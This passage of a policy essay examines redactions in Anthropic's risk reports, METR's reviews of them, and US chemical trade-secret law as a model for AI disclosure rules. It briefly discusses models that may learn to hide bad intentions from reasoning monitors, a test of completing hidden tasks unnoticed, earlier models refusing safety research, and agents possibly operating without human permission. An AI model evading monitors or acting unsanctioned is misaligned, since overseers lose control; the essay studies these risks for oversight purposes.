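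A mistake in Anthropic's account of its own training shows why that matters. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocuous. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out, which would make their absence weaker evidence that it has none.

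Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and attributed the error to internal miscommunication. Comparing the redacted and full texts would probably not have revealed the problem, because the company itself had misunderstood its training.

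METR has not been able to publish Anthropic's answers to the list. It tried to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but completed only one interview before finishing its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### The Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 contains five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason for it. In this respect the notes improved on Anthropic's earlier ones, which did not give a separate reason for each redaction.

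| Subject of the passage with the redaction | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|
| Errors that suggest the model is too unreliable to hide its goals | Intellectual property |
| Automatic filters on training data | Intellectual property |
| Use of Claude by other AI developers | Intellectual property |
| Similarity between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Intellectual property |
| The rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights | Public safety |

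Each footnote gives a reason for the redaction but describes the removed material only as "some content," so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a figure or a page, or what kind of information it was. The pilot's notes sometimes described the missing material, such as the estimate of effective compute, but did not connect it to a particular reason. SB 53 requires companies to describe both the character of a redaction and its justification, so a company would have to combine the two approaches to comply.

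METR corrected two of the labels in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that most of the passages marked as intellectual property concerned Anthropic's intellectual property, but said that one contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic mentions commercial sensitivity as a reason for redaction in the general notice at the front of its report. METR did not identify the passage, but it seems most likely to be the one on other AI developers, because that one concerns customers more than technology.

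The error would matter more under SB 53, because the passage would have to qualify as a trade secret. "Intellectual property" is a poor substitute for "trade secret" because it also includes patents and copyrights, which protect published material.

METR would have labeled the remaining redaction "public safety and operational security". The surrounding text is about protecting model weights, so a careful reader could have guessed that the redaction also protected Anthropic's own systems. But a reader would have needed the full text to know that a passage marked as intellectual property contained none.

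METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it found that Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself. A redaction like that passes a test of reasonable balance, but it might not meet SB 53's requirement that a redaction be necessary.

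The redacted passages had no large influence on METR's conclusions, and Anthropic's private messages to METR had more. Anthropic claimed, as it had in the pilot, that its new model was similar enough to the previous one for past experience to be reassuring. METR disagreed, partly because of what it had learned privately about changes in scale and training. It thought the changes were large enough, or plausibly so, that the behavior of Opus 4.5 could not give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR rated this as a minor issue, but readers can't judge the rating because the relevant passage of the report has a redaction and METR could not publish the private details.

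METR's review came later relative to publication than it had for the pilot. In 2025 Anthropic revised the pilot report before publishing it alongside METR's review. In 2026 it published the Opus 4.6 report first, and METR began its official review a day later. METR (2026) released its findings in March, after people had been using the model for weeks. METR acknowledged that those weeks of use without a major incident made it more confident in its conclusion.

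METR published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the version it received on February 11 and one of a revision Anthropic sent on March 3. It recommends the review of the February version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and its findings on the redactions are the same in both. It also listed the objections it dropped after the revision, two significant and six minor, so readers can see what Anthropic fixed. For the pilot, METR had disclosed only that the number of issues fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft to 3 and 9 in the final review.

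### Information that was never in the report

METR's verdict covers only the text that Anthropic redacted. METR acknowledges that Anthropic also told it things that do not appear in the Opus 4.6 report, and that it did not review whether Anthropic should have included them. METR still mentions several of them in its criticism of the evidence.

In one test, the model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reported a success rate of 18% when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. It told METR privately that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the true rate was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The report doesn't mention the problems at that point, so it has no redaction there.

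In another case, Anthropic used a model to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It disclosed that the scan had failed for "a small minority" of the tasks, and METR published the figure, 4%. METR was less concerned after learning privately that people at Anthropic had done a basic check of the tasks the scan missed. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish these facts, but it had not put them in its own report.

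METR found a third gap without any special access. To support its claim that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities, Anthropic wrote in the risk report that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to Anthropic's published system card, five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. The risk report did not include the original answers.

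Sometimes METR withdrew an objection because of information that the public cannot see. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR wanted to know why, and Anthropic explained privately. METR then marked the issue as resolved without publishing the explanation. It is useful for readers to know that an outsider was satisfied, but they cannot judge the explanation for themselves.

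### METR's dependence on the developer

METR had no legal right to any of this information, whereas the Illinois law will entitle auditors to unredacted text starting in 2028. Anthropic chose its reviewer, proposed the criteria and decided how to answer the questions. It also reviewed what METR wrote, because the two had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

METR had a similar problem with OpenAI. When it evaluated GPT-5 earlier in 2025, it used a comparable list of assumptions for the company to confirm, and OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. The report covered METR's own tests and did not compare a full OpenAI document with a redacted one, so it gave the public no verdict on OpenAI's redactions. Anthropic's arrangement let the developer review METR's text and also gave the public a verdict on the redactions.

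The conditions Anthropic set for METR in 2025 were mild. Anthropic did not change METR's review of the pilot and agreed to link to it as written. METR informally understood that the conditions were meant to prevent leaks, not to give Anthropic approval over its conclusions.

The 2026 terms gave Anthropic more power. It could veto publication of METR's review or require redactions, though METR could tell readers about any required redactions. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less of what it knew about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training, and it disclosed that it had done so. It said the missing information was not essential to any of its major conclusions.

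Like the material redactions in the pilot, the rephrasing concerned the size of the step from one model to the next. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to protect that figure, but its argument that its models were safe also relied on the step being small. A company with a veto could in principle block a review that concluded the step was too large, and the public might never learn that the review existed. The risk was lower for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout the review that it was taking place. METR has since assessed later Anthropic reports. It wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details from its reviews but not stop it from publishing them.

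## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: the public and private versions

Anthropic's redactions in its sabotage reports mostly removed supporting detail, but in its August 2026 risk report the company withheld text that bore directly on a conclusion. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its best estimate just below double and added that the true figure might be higher. METR read both versions, but its account of the difference came out only in November, about twelve weeks after the report.

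Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers three dangers: models that act against their developer's intentions, AI that automates AI research, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Automated research is a danger because a company whose models help build their successors may produce stronger models faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets an early warning threshold for this danger, and the August discussion centered on whether research was moving twice as fast. Anthropic had revised both the threshold and its redaction rules since its previous risk report.

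The August report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that this is a long gap at the current pace, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so.

### Just under two

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. Anthropic also said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public wording with the private wording that METR saw.

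| Source of the estimate | How much AI was speeding up research |
|---|---|
| Public version | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from the private figures | 1.97, on one of Anthropic's leading indicators |

The public wording is literally consistent with METR's figure, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" can't tell whether the company's estimate is 1.2 or 1.97, and has no reason to suspect that the company thought the factor might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right because nobody can measure the speed of research to within 0.03.

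Anthropic can partly defend answering "no" because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which made "no" the better of the two answers. But it did not have to answer yes or no, and it gave neither answer in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An early warning is meant to come while the danger is still small, and the public needs to know when a company passes the threshold so that it can check what the company does next. The withheld text was therefore material to the threshold question, even though it did not change METR's view of the overall risk. METR had also accepted the low-risk conclusion in the February 2026 report's section on automated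 research, but found the evidence inadequate.

Marking the redaction would not have solved the problem by itself. If Anthropic had published "not yet by a factor of 2 [removed: detailed estimate; commercially sensitive]", most readers would have assumed that the missing estimate comfortably supported the claim. A better version would have kept the uncertainty and removed only the data: "Our central estimate is slightly below 2, and we may already exceed it [removed: the measurements behind the estimate]".

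It is hard to see how a competitor could have used that sentence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November publications, and it let METR publish the 1.97 figure. A July figure is less sensitive in November than in August, but this one gives only a speed and no information about method.

### What METR saw in the autumn

METR published its review on November 5 alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had announced in October that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks,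 training compute, headcount and AI use.

The data also included scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

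Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Many people saw the estimate without that caveat. For instance, the Associated Press story in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opens with the finding that the company is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago.

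METR's factor of 2 has a different baseline from the one in the August report. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whereas Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. That is below 2, but the old pace already included some help from AI, so the gain over research without AI would be larger. METR's estimate also describes October, three months after the date the August report covers. It therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's public claim was false in July.

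### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

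The strongest evidence METR could publish was a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic combines many tests into a single score, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI. METR found that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

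A skeptic with only those numbers could believe that little had changed. METR's confidence that something had changed rested partly on evidence the skeptic cannot see. Anthropic did allow one valuable disclosure, the scores of models it had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the released models' scores alone could be read as a sudden jump by one model, with no change in the underlying rate. That reading no longer fits once the internal models' scores are included.

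Some of the weakest evidence is also public. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted by emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The company's own measurements of algorithmic progress remain private.

The redaction of the bottleneck analysis probably matters most for forecasting AI progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. If that is right, governments have much less time to prepare than they would if a shortage of chips or data were about to slow progress. Readers cannot examine the reasoning, and METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

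METR also reported a gap that was not due to redaction. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. When a company redacts a finding, the evaluator still knows what it was, but here METR had no finding and could tell the public only that the check had stopped.

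### How redaction summaries work

METR put a short redaction summary at the top of both November documents. The summary covers what the company had the right to remove, whether it did so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR negotiated the right to publish this information, so the company can't hide that it removed evidence.

METR had used a simpler version in its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the companies' internal AI agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It found that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to shut down. In the report's summary, METR said that nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted in the text.

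| METR document (2026) | What the company could do | What METR stated in its summary |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report | Redact or anonymize its own non-public information | No important redactions beyond those noted in the text |
| October review of another section of the August report | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions |
| November review of the automated research section | Redact non-public information | METR describes every redaction important to its conclusions |
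| November assessment | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The October document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was a light review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in it that they had worked only from the internal version of the report and under older terms, including Anthropic's veto. The summary for the November assessment mentions no veto, and Brinsa reports that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR had wanted this change, but it now had to publish much less of its evidence.

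METR calls a summary "qualified" when it has to warn about important redactions. Accountants use the same word when they approve a company's books with an exception. An accountant's qualified opinion has a fairly definite meaning, and investors know how to respond to it. METR's summaries are too new for that, and the label depends largely on which redactions METR considers important, which it called a subjective judgment in the four-company report.

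METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with the companies, so it set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Any participant could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its private information. METR names four participants, and readers can't know whether a fifth withdrew. In November it added that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

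A reader who can't see the evidence can still learn a good deal from a summary. If METR reports no important redactions, the reader can treat the document much like an ordinary research paper and check whether the published evidence supports the conclusions. If METR reports many, the conclusion is closer to expert testimony, and its value depends on METR's competence and honesty. But the summary doesn't show how the hidden evidence affected the conclusion. The redacted material in the November assessment might have led METR to raise its estimate above the benchmark trend, or kept METR from going higher.

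### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answers

Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks earlier, it had argued that it could not share everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. After METR's assessment, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

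This reason combines self-interest with a safety argument. If faster AI progress is dangerous, telling rivals how to speed up is dangerous too, so the company may be right even though it stands to profit from the secret. A list of research bottlenecks would show a competitor where to spend its money. The argument is much weaker for hiding the rough size of a speed-up. SB 53 would have required Anthropic to fit the reason under one of the law's five grounds for redaction, most likely trade secrets. Forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress could well qualify.

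Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had set out the opposing case in September. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. She argues that outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, and should be able to judge the hard scientific questions for themselves. She gives three reasons:

- Companies learn safety practices from one another mainly through public documents.
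- Scientists outside the companies have different incentives, and can't contribute to safety standards without the evidence.
- Readers can tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one only by examining its evidence and methods.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around redactions. Her first reason is also weak for this report, since companies that learned why Anthropic was speeding up would probably use that knowledge to speed up too. Her last reason applies fully, because METR's team might have weighed the private evidence badly and no outsider could find out. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

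Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could address the company's objection about rivals if Congress kept the material confidential. It would let people who don't depend on Anthropic for future access see the evidence.

After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy had already been crossed. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it had not observed the speed-up in its current models. Under the policy, either an expected or an observed speed-up counts, so the company could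 say it had met the threshold without conceding that its August claim was wrong.

The public can't check when Anthropic formed that expectation. METR saw forecasts but could not describe them. If Anthropic was already forecasting a large speed-up in July, it could perhaps have made the same announcement in August. If its forecasts changed in the autumn, the timing was reasonable.

### Whether SB 53 could cover the difference

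California has not publicly raised this question with Anthropic, so any answer must be inferred from the Act's wording. The redaction clause probably doesn't apply, because Anthropic issues its risk reports under its own policy. The ban on misleading statements also covers documents that the Act doesn't require, so it is the more promising route for the state.

The state would first have to connect the statement to catastrophic risk, which the Act defines in terms of mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A claim about the speed of research does not obviously concern either. However, Anthropic made the claim in a section arguing that automated research posed little risk of catastrophe, so the Attorney General could present it as part of that argument. Anthropic would reply that METR read the private version and still agreed that the risk was low.

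The state would also have to show that the statement was materially misleading. A literally true statement can still mislead if a company gives its conclusion but leaves out its own serious doubts, and the private wording is good evidence that Anthropic had such doubts. But the state would probably lose on these facts, because the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would be a strong defense. Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, and it thought the real figure was probably lower still.

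It would have a much better case against a company that privately estimated 2.3 and told the public "not yet by a factor of 2", but it would have difficulty finding out. Here the public knows about the private wording only because Anthropic gave METR the full report and allowed METR to describe it.

The Act's other tools look weaker. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, but *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the state could not argue that Anthropic had broken a promise in that framework about models it uses internally.

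Anthropic's confidential filings on internal use might include the same doubts as the private report, but it is unclear whether the Office of Emergency Services could share the filings with the Attorney General.

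## How US chemical law tests trade secret claims

American chemical companies have less choice than Anthropic had about showing an outsider what they keep private. Since 1986, a factory that wants to keep a hazardous chemical's name out of a public report has had to give the name and its reasons to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and anyone who doubts the reasons can ask the agency to rule on them. In 2016, Congress strengthened a second chemical law to require the EPA to check many claims without waiting for a complaint. Hattingh, who criticized SB 53 because nobody tests redactions made under it, cited the rules on hazardous chemicals when he proposed amendments to the AI laws.

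### The emergency planning law

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act requires facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they hold or release, so that fire departments, local planners and neighbors know about them. Section 322, as printed in the U.S. Code, lets a company withhold only the specific identity of a chemical, and the company must give the generic class in its place, such as "chlorinated solvent". A company can't claim any trade secret in the notice it sends when a dangerous chemical escapes, according to EPA guidance (2022).

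The company has to show four things:

- It has told nobody the name except officials, its own employees and people bound by confidentiality agreements, and it takes reasonable measures to protect it.
- No other law requires it to make the name public.
- Disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position.
- Others could not readily discover the name by reverse engineering.

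The third condition is stricter than the general federal definition of a trade secret, which accepts value that is merely potential.

The company sends the EPA the withheld chemical name and an explanation of how each condition applies. EPA's *EPCRA Trade Secret Forms and Instructions* describes a form with six questions, and the company must certify its answers. The public can read the explanation, except for the name and anything else the EPA accepts as confidential. A neighbor can therefore criticize the company's reasons for withholding the name without knowing what it is.

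Anyone can petition the EPA to disclose a name, and the agency can also start a review itself. The review works as follows:

1. The EPA has 30 days to decide whether the company's explanation would justify secrecy if everything in it were true.
2. If it would, the company has 30 days to send detailed evidence. If not, the company has 30 days to appeal or, with good cause, to add to its explanation.
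3. The EPA decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. A petitioner who loses can go to court. A company that loses on the evidence has 30 days to appeal to the EPA, and can then go to court.

The first step takes little work because officials only have to read the explanation. They would quickly reject a claim that said only "trade secret".

When the EPA rejects a trade secret claim, the company loses its secret, but it owes a penalty only if the EPA also finds the claim frivolous. The U.S. Code sets the penalty at $25,000 per claim. Inflation adjustments have raised it to $71,545, according to a copy of the federal penalty table on CustomsMobile.

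Some people can get a chemical's name even when the trade secret claim is valid. A doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient can demand it, and in an emergency the company must provide it without waiting for a signed confidentiality agreement. Governors and congressional committees can get it from the EPA. The public can't get the name, but the state or the EPA must identify the chemical's harmful effects and tell anyone who asks.

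Few companies use the procedure. The EPA estimates that 55 facilities spend a total of 7,021 hours a year on it, or about 128 hours each, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a 2026 federal notice. This may be because the duty to explain deters weak claims, or because few chemical names are worth hiding.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act covers what companies tell the EPA about the chemicals they make, including notices about new ones. Companies used to claim secrecy routinely. The Vermont Legislature's *Decades of Out of Control CBI* (2025) cites a 2007 EPA statement that about 95% of notices about new chemicals contained information the company had marked as confidential business information (CBI).

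Since the 2016 amendments, section 14 of the Act has required a company to make its claim when it submits the information. The company must state that the claim meets conditions much like the four above, and one of its officials must certify this. The company must also justify the claim, except for descriptions of manufacturing processes, sales information, suppliers' names and several other categories.

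The EPA then has 90 days to decide. It must review nearly every claim that hides the identity of a chemical on the market, and a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims that need justification. It gives written reasons for any denial and normally waits 30 days before disclosing the information, so that the company can sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the information stays secret.

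Claims that need justification also expire after 10 years. A company can renew a claim as often as it likes, but must justify it again each time. The first claims reached the 10-year limit on June 22, 2026, according to the EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). The EPA posts a monthly list of claims about to expire, and companies must request an extension at least 30 days before a claim expires.

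The Act gives safety information much less protection. A company cannot keep a health and safety study confidential once the chemical is on the market, except for details that would reveal how it makes the chemical or the proportions of a mixture. The EPA must also disclose otherwise protected information when necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and it may not weigh the cost to the company. If the EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

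The EPA assigns a code to each chemical whose name stays secret and uses it in every public document about that chemical. Readers can then connect two studies of the same unnamed substance. AI developers could likewise give each confidential test a code, so that readers could tell whether this year's system card reports the same test as last year's.

### The EPA's record

Two versions of EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, published six months apart, show how the reviews have gone since June 2016.

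| Cases | By October 1, 2024 | By April 1, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to review | 23,079 | 25,027 | +1,948 |
| All claims approved | 6,333 | 6,483 | +150 |
| All claims denied | 2,846 | 3,042 | +196 |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,050 | 1,168 | +118 |
| Closed without a decision | 5,841 | 6,814 | +973 |
| Listed as still under review | 7,121 | 17,364 | +10,243 |

By April 2025, companies had lost at least part of their claim in 4,210 of the 10,693 decided cases, or 39%, even though they knew an official might check. A company can lose because it failed to supply a justification, so the rate doesn't measure dishonesty. Still, it is a reason to doubt that AI developers, whose redactions no official routinely checks, get nearly all of theirs right.

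The last row of the table looks wrong. If the EPA had 25,027 cases, decided 10,693 and closed another 6,814, about 7,500 should remain, not 17,364. The October figures add up almost exactly. The 17,364 figure may be a misprint or may count something else, so 7,500 is the safer estimate.

Only 1,948 cases arrived in the six months before April 2025, so at least 5,500 cases in the backlog were more than six months old, although the general limit is 90 days. Some belong to a separate review of older chemicals, whose deadline the EPA moved from February 2024 to February 2026. Computer problems also delayed the work, and in 2024 the agency issued final decisions on only 254 of 520 chemicals. Companies benefit from the delay because their information stays secret until the EPA decides.

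Companies also challenge disclosure in court. In March 2026 the chemical maker Arkema sued the EPA over an order, issued in another case, that would release confidential parts of Arkema's filings under a protective order. Mondaq's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports Arkema's argument that the order would disclose too much without protecting it well enough.

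### Secret ingredients in fracking

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil and gas, and most states where they operate require them to list the ingredients. The companies' secrecy claims get much looser oversight than claims made to the EPA. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the reports that companies filed from 2014 to 2022 in FracFocus, an industry-supported national database. It counted a chemical as secret when the company had entered "proprietary", "trade secret" or a similar phrase in place of the chemical's registry number.

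Companies withheld the identity of at least one chemical in 83% of the reports, and the share rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. Over the whole period, it was 86.2% in Texas and 0.4% in California, or eight reports out of 2,253. California had passed a law against withholding chemical identities, and all eight exceptions were for offshore jobs or jobs that had begun before 2014. That law is much stricter than California's AI law, which leaves redactions to the developer, yet oil companies still filed more than 2,000 reports in the state.

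These figures measure how often companies claim secrecy, not how often those claims are unjustified. *Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2025), a study of 47,500 wells in seven states that require companies to justify their claims, found signs that many of the secrets are real. After Congress strengthened trade secret law in 2016, the use of secret ingredients rose by 22 percentage points in the states whose own protection had been weaker. Wells with secret ingredients were also more productive on average, and the study found little evidence that companies used secrecy to hide toxic chemicals.

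Companies still often kept chemicals secret where states required a justification. In data that Underhill and colleagues collected, companies in those seven states withheld a chemical in 58% to 89% of reports.

FracFocus also tried a compromise that let companies list all their ingredients together without showing which product contained which, so rivals couldn't see the recipes. Underhill and colleagues recount an earlier study in which this worked at first, with companies withholding something in 76% of the new forms, compared with 93% of the old ones. By the end of 2018, the rate was slightly higher for the new forms, at 88% against 85%. Giving companies a way to disclose ingredients without revealing their recipes evidently isn't enough if they can still withhold information.

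### Hattingh's two amendments

Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception that would stop developers from redacting trade secrets the public needs to understand catastrophic risks. Legislators could still exempt specific items from disclosure, such as model weights, and require disclosure of others, such as the descriptions of testing techniques that readers need to judge whether the tests are adequate. He cites Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks, which let the state require disclosure of health and safety information even if it is a trade secret.

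The exception would seldom apply by itself, because the developer would have to conclude that the information was indispensable, that there was no other way to inform the public, and that no other ground, such as public safety, allowed the redaction. A company has little reason to reach that conclusion against its own interests, so the exception depends on his other amendment, which would let the attorney general contest redactions. Legislators could make that review optional or compulsory, decide how much the developer has to prove, or assign the review to an independent body.

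| Step | Emergency planning law | Toxic substances law | Hattingh's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government receives the secret | Always | Always | Always |
| Who starts a review | Anyone, or the EPA | The EPA, automatically for many claims | The attorney general |
| Time limit for the first decision | 30 days | 90 days | None specified |
| Company's chance to respond | Evidence, an appeal, then court | A lawsuit before disclosure | A hearing, and an offer of other wording |
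| What the public gets despite a valid secret | The chemical's harmful effects | Health and safety studies, and information needed to prevent an unreasonable risk | Information needed to understand catastrophic risks |
| Expiry | None | 10 years, renewable | None specified |

Hattingh notes that the federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition for a review of a trade secret claim, but his own procedure doesn't. Adding this would be useful, because the biologist who suspected that a developer had wrongly hidden its threshold for biological safeguards could then demand a decision, whereas in New York she can only complain. Hattingh also proposes no penalty for frivolous claims, though SB 53's existing fine might cover them.

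### Whether AI reports are too different

A chemical's name is a single fact that a company must enter in a required field on a form, and if the name is withheld, the generic class gives readers a rough idea of what is missing. An AI safety test may take several pages to describe, and a reviewer would have to decide how much of the description the developer could remove. The developer could also avoid the review by writing a vaguer description, as it can under SB 53. The approach used for chemicals would work better for AI if the law also required developers to fill in fixed fields, such as a test's score, the score at which the developer would delay release, and whether any method always got past a safeguard.

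A developer could also point out that Congress asks for no justification when a company hides a manufacturing process, and that these claims don't expire after 10 years. If a safety test counts as a process, this rule favors secrecy. But the closest equivalent of a manufacturing process is the training method. A test of whether a model helps people make weapons is more like a health and safety study, which companies can't keep secret. Some tests fall into both categories because testers use a confidential training technique to bring out a model's abilities. A reasonable compromise for those tests is to follow the rule for chemical studies, which is to publish the study and cut only what would reveal the process.

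Staffing is a bigger problem. The EPA, a large federal agency, has fallen thousands of cases behind, and New York's AI office has only begun to hire. However, a state would have far fewer claims to review. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. If ten developers each published ten such reports a year, they would make 500 redactions, about an eighth of the number of cases the EPA was receiving each year. Each redaction would be harder to judge, because the reviewer would need to know whether other laboratories already used the technique. The state could rule on every petition and review a sample of the other redactions. It could also charge developers for the specialists, as New York already charges them for its office's running costs.

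The timetable in chemical law would be too slow for AI. A 10-year limit is too long to matter for models that companies replace within months, and the 30-day periods in the emergency planning law can add up to 90 days before anyone reaches a court. An AI developer's redaction could instead lapse after a year unless the developer justified it again.

Sending every secret to the government also creates a risk of leaks. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone who obtains protected information under the law and willfully discloses it can go to prison for up to a year. That penalty may be enough protection for a drilling fluid formula, since a leak would mainly hurt its owner. A leaked method of defeating a model's safeguards could hurt many other people, so a state could send its reviewer to read such passages at the developer's office. Illinois will let developers require the same of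 their auditors.
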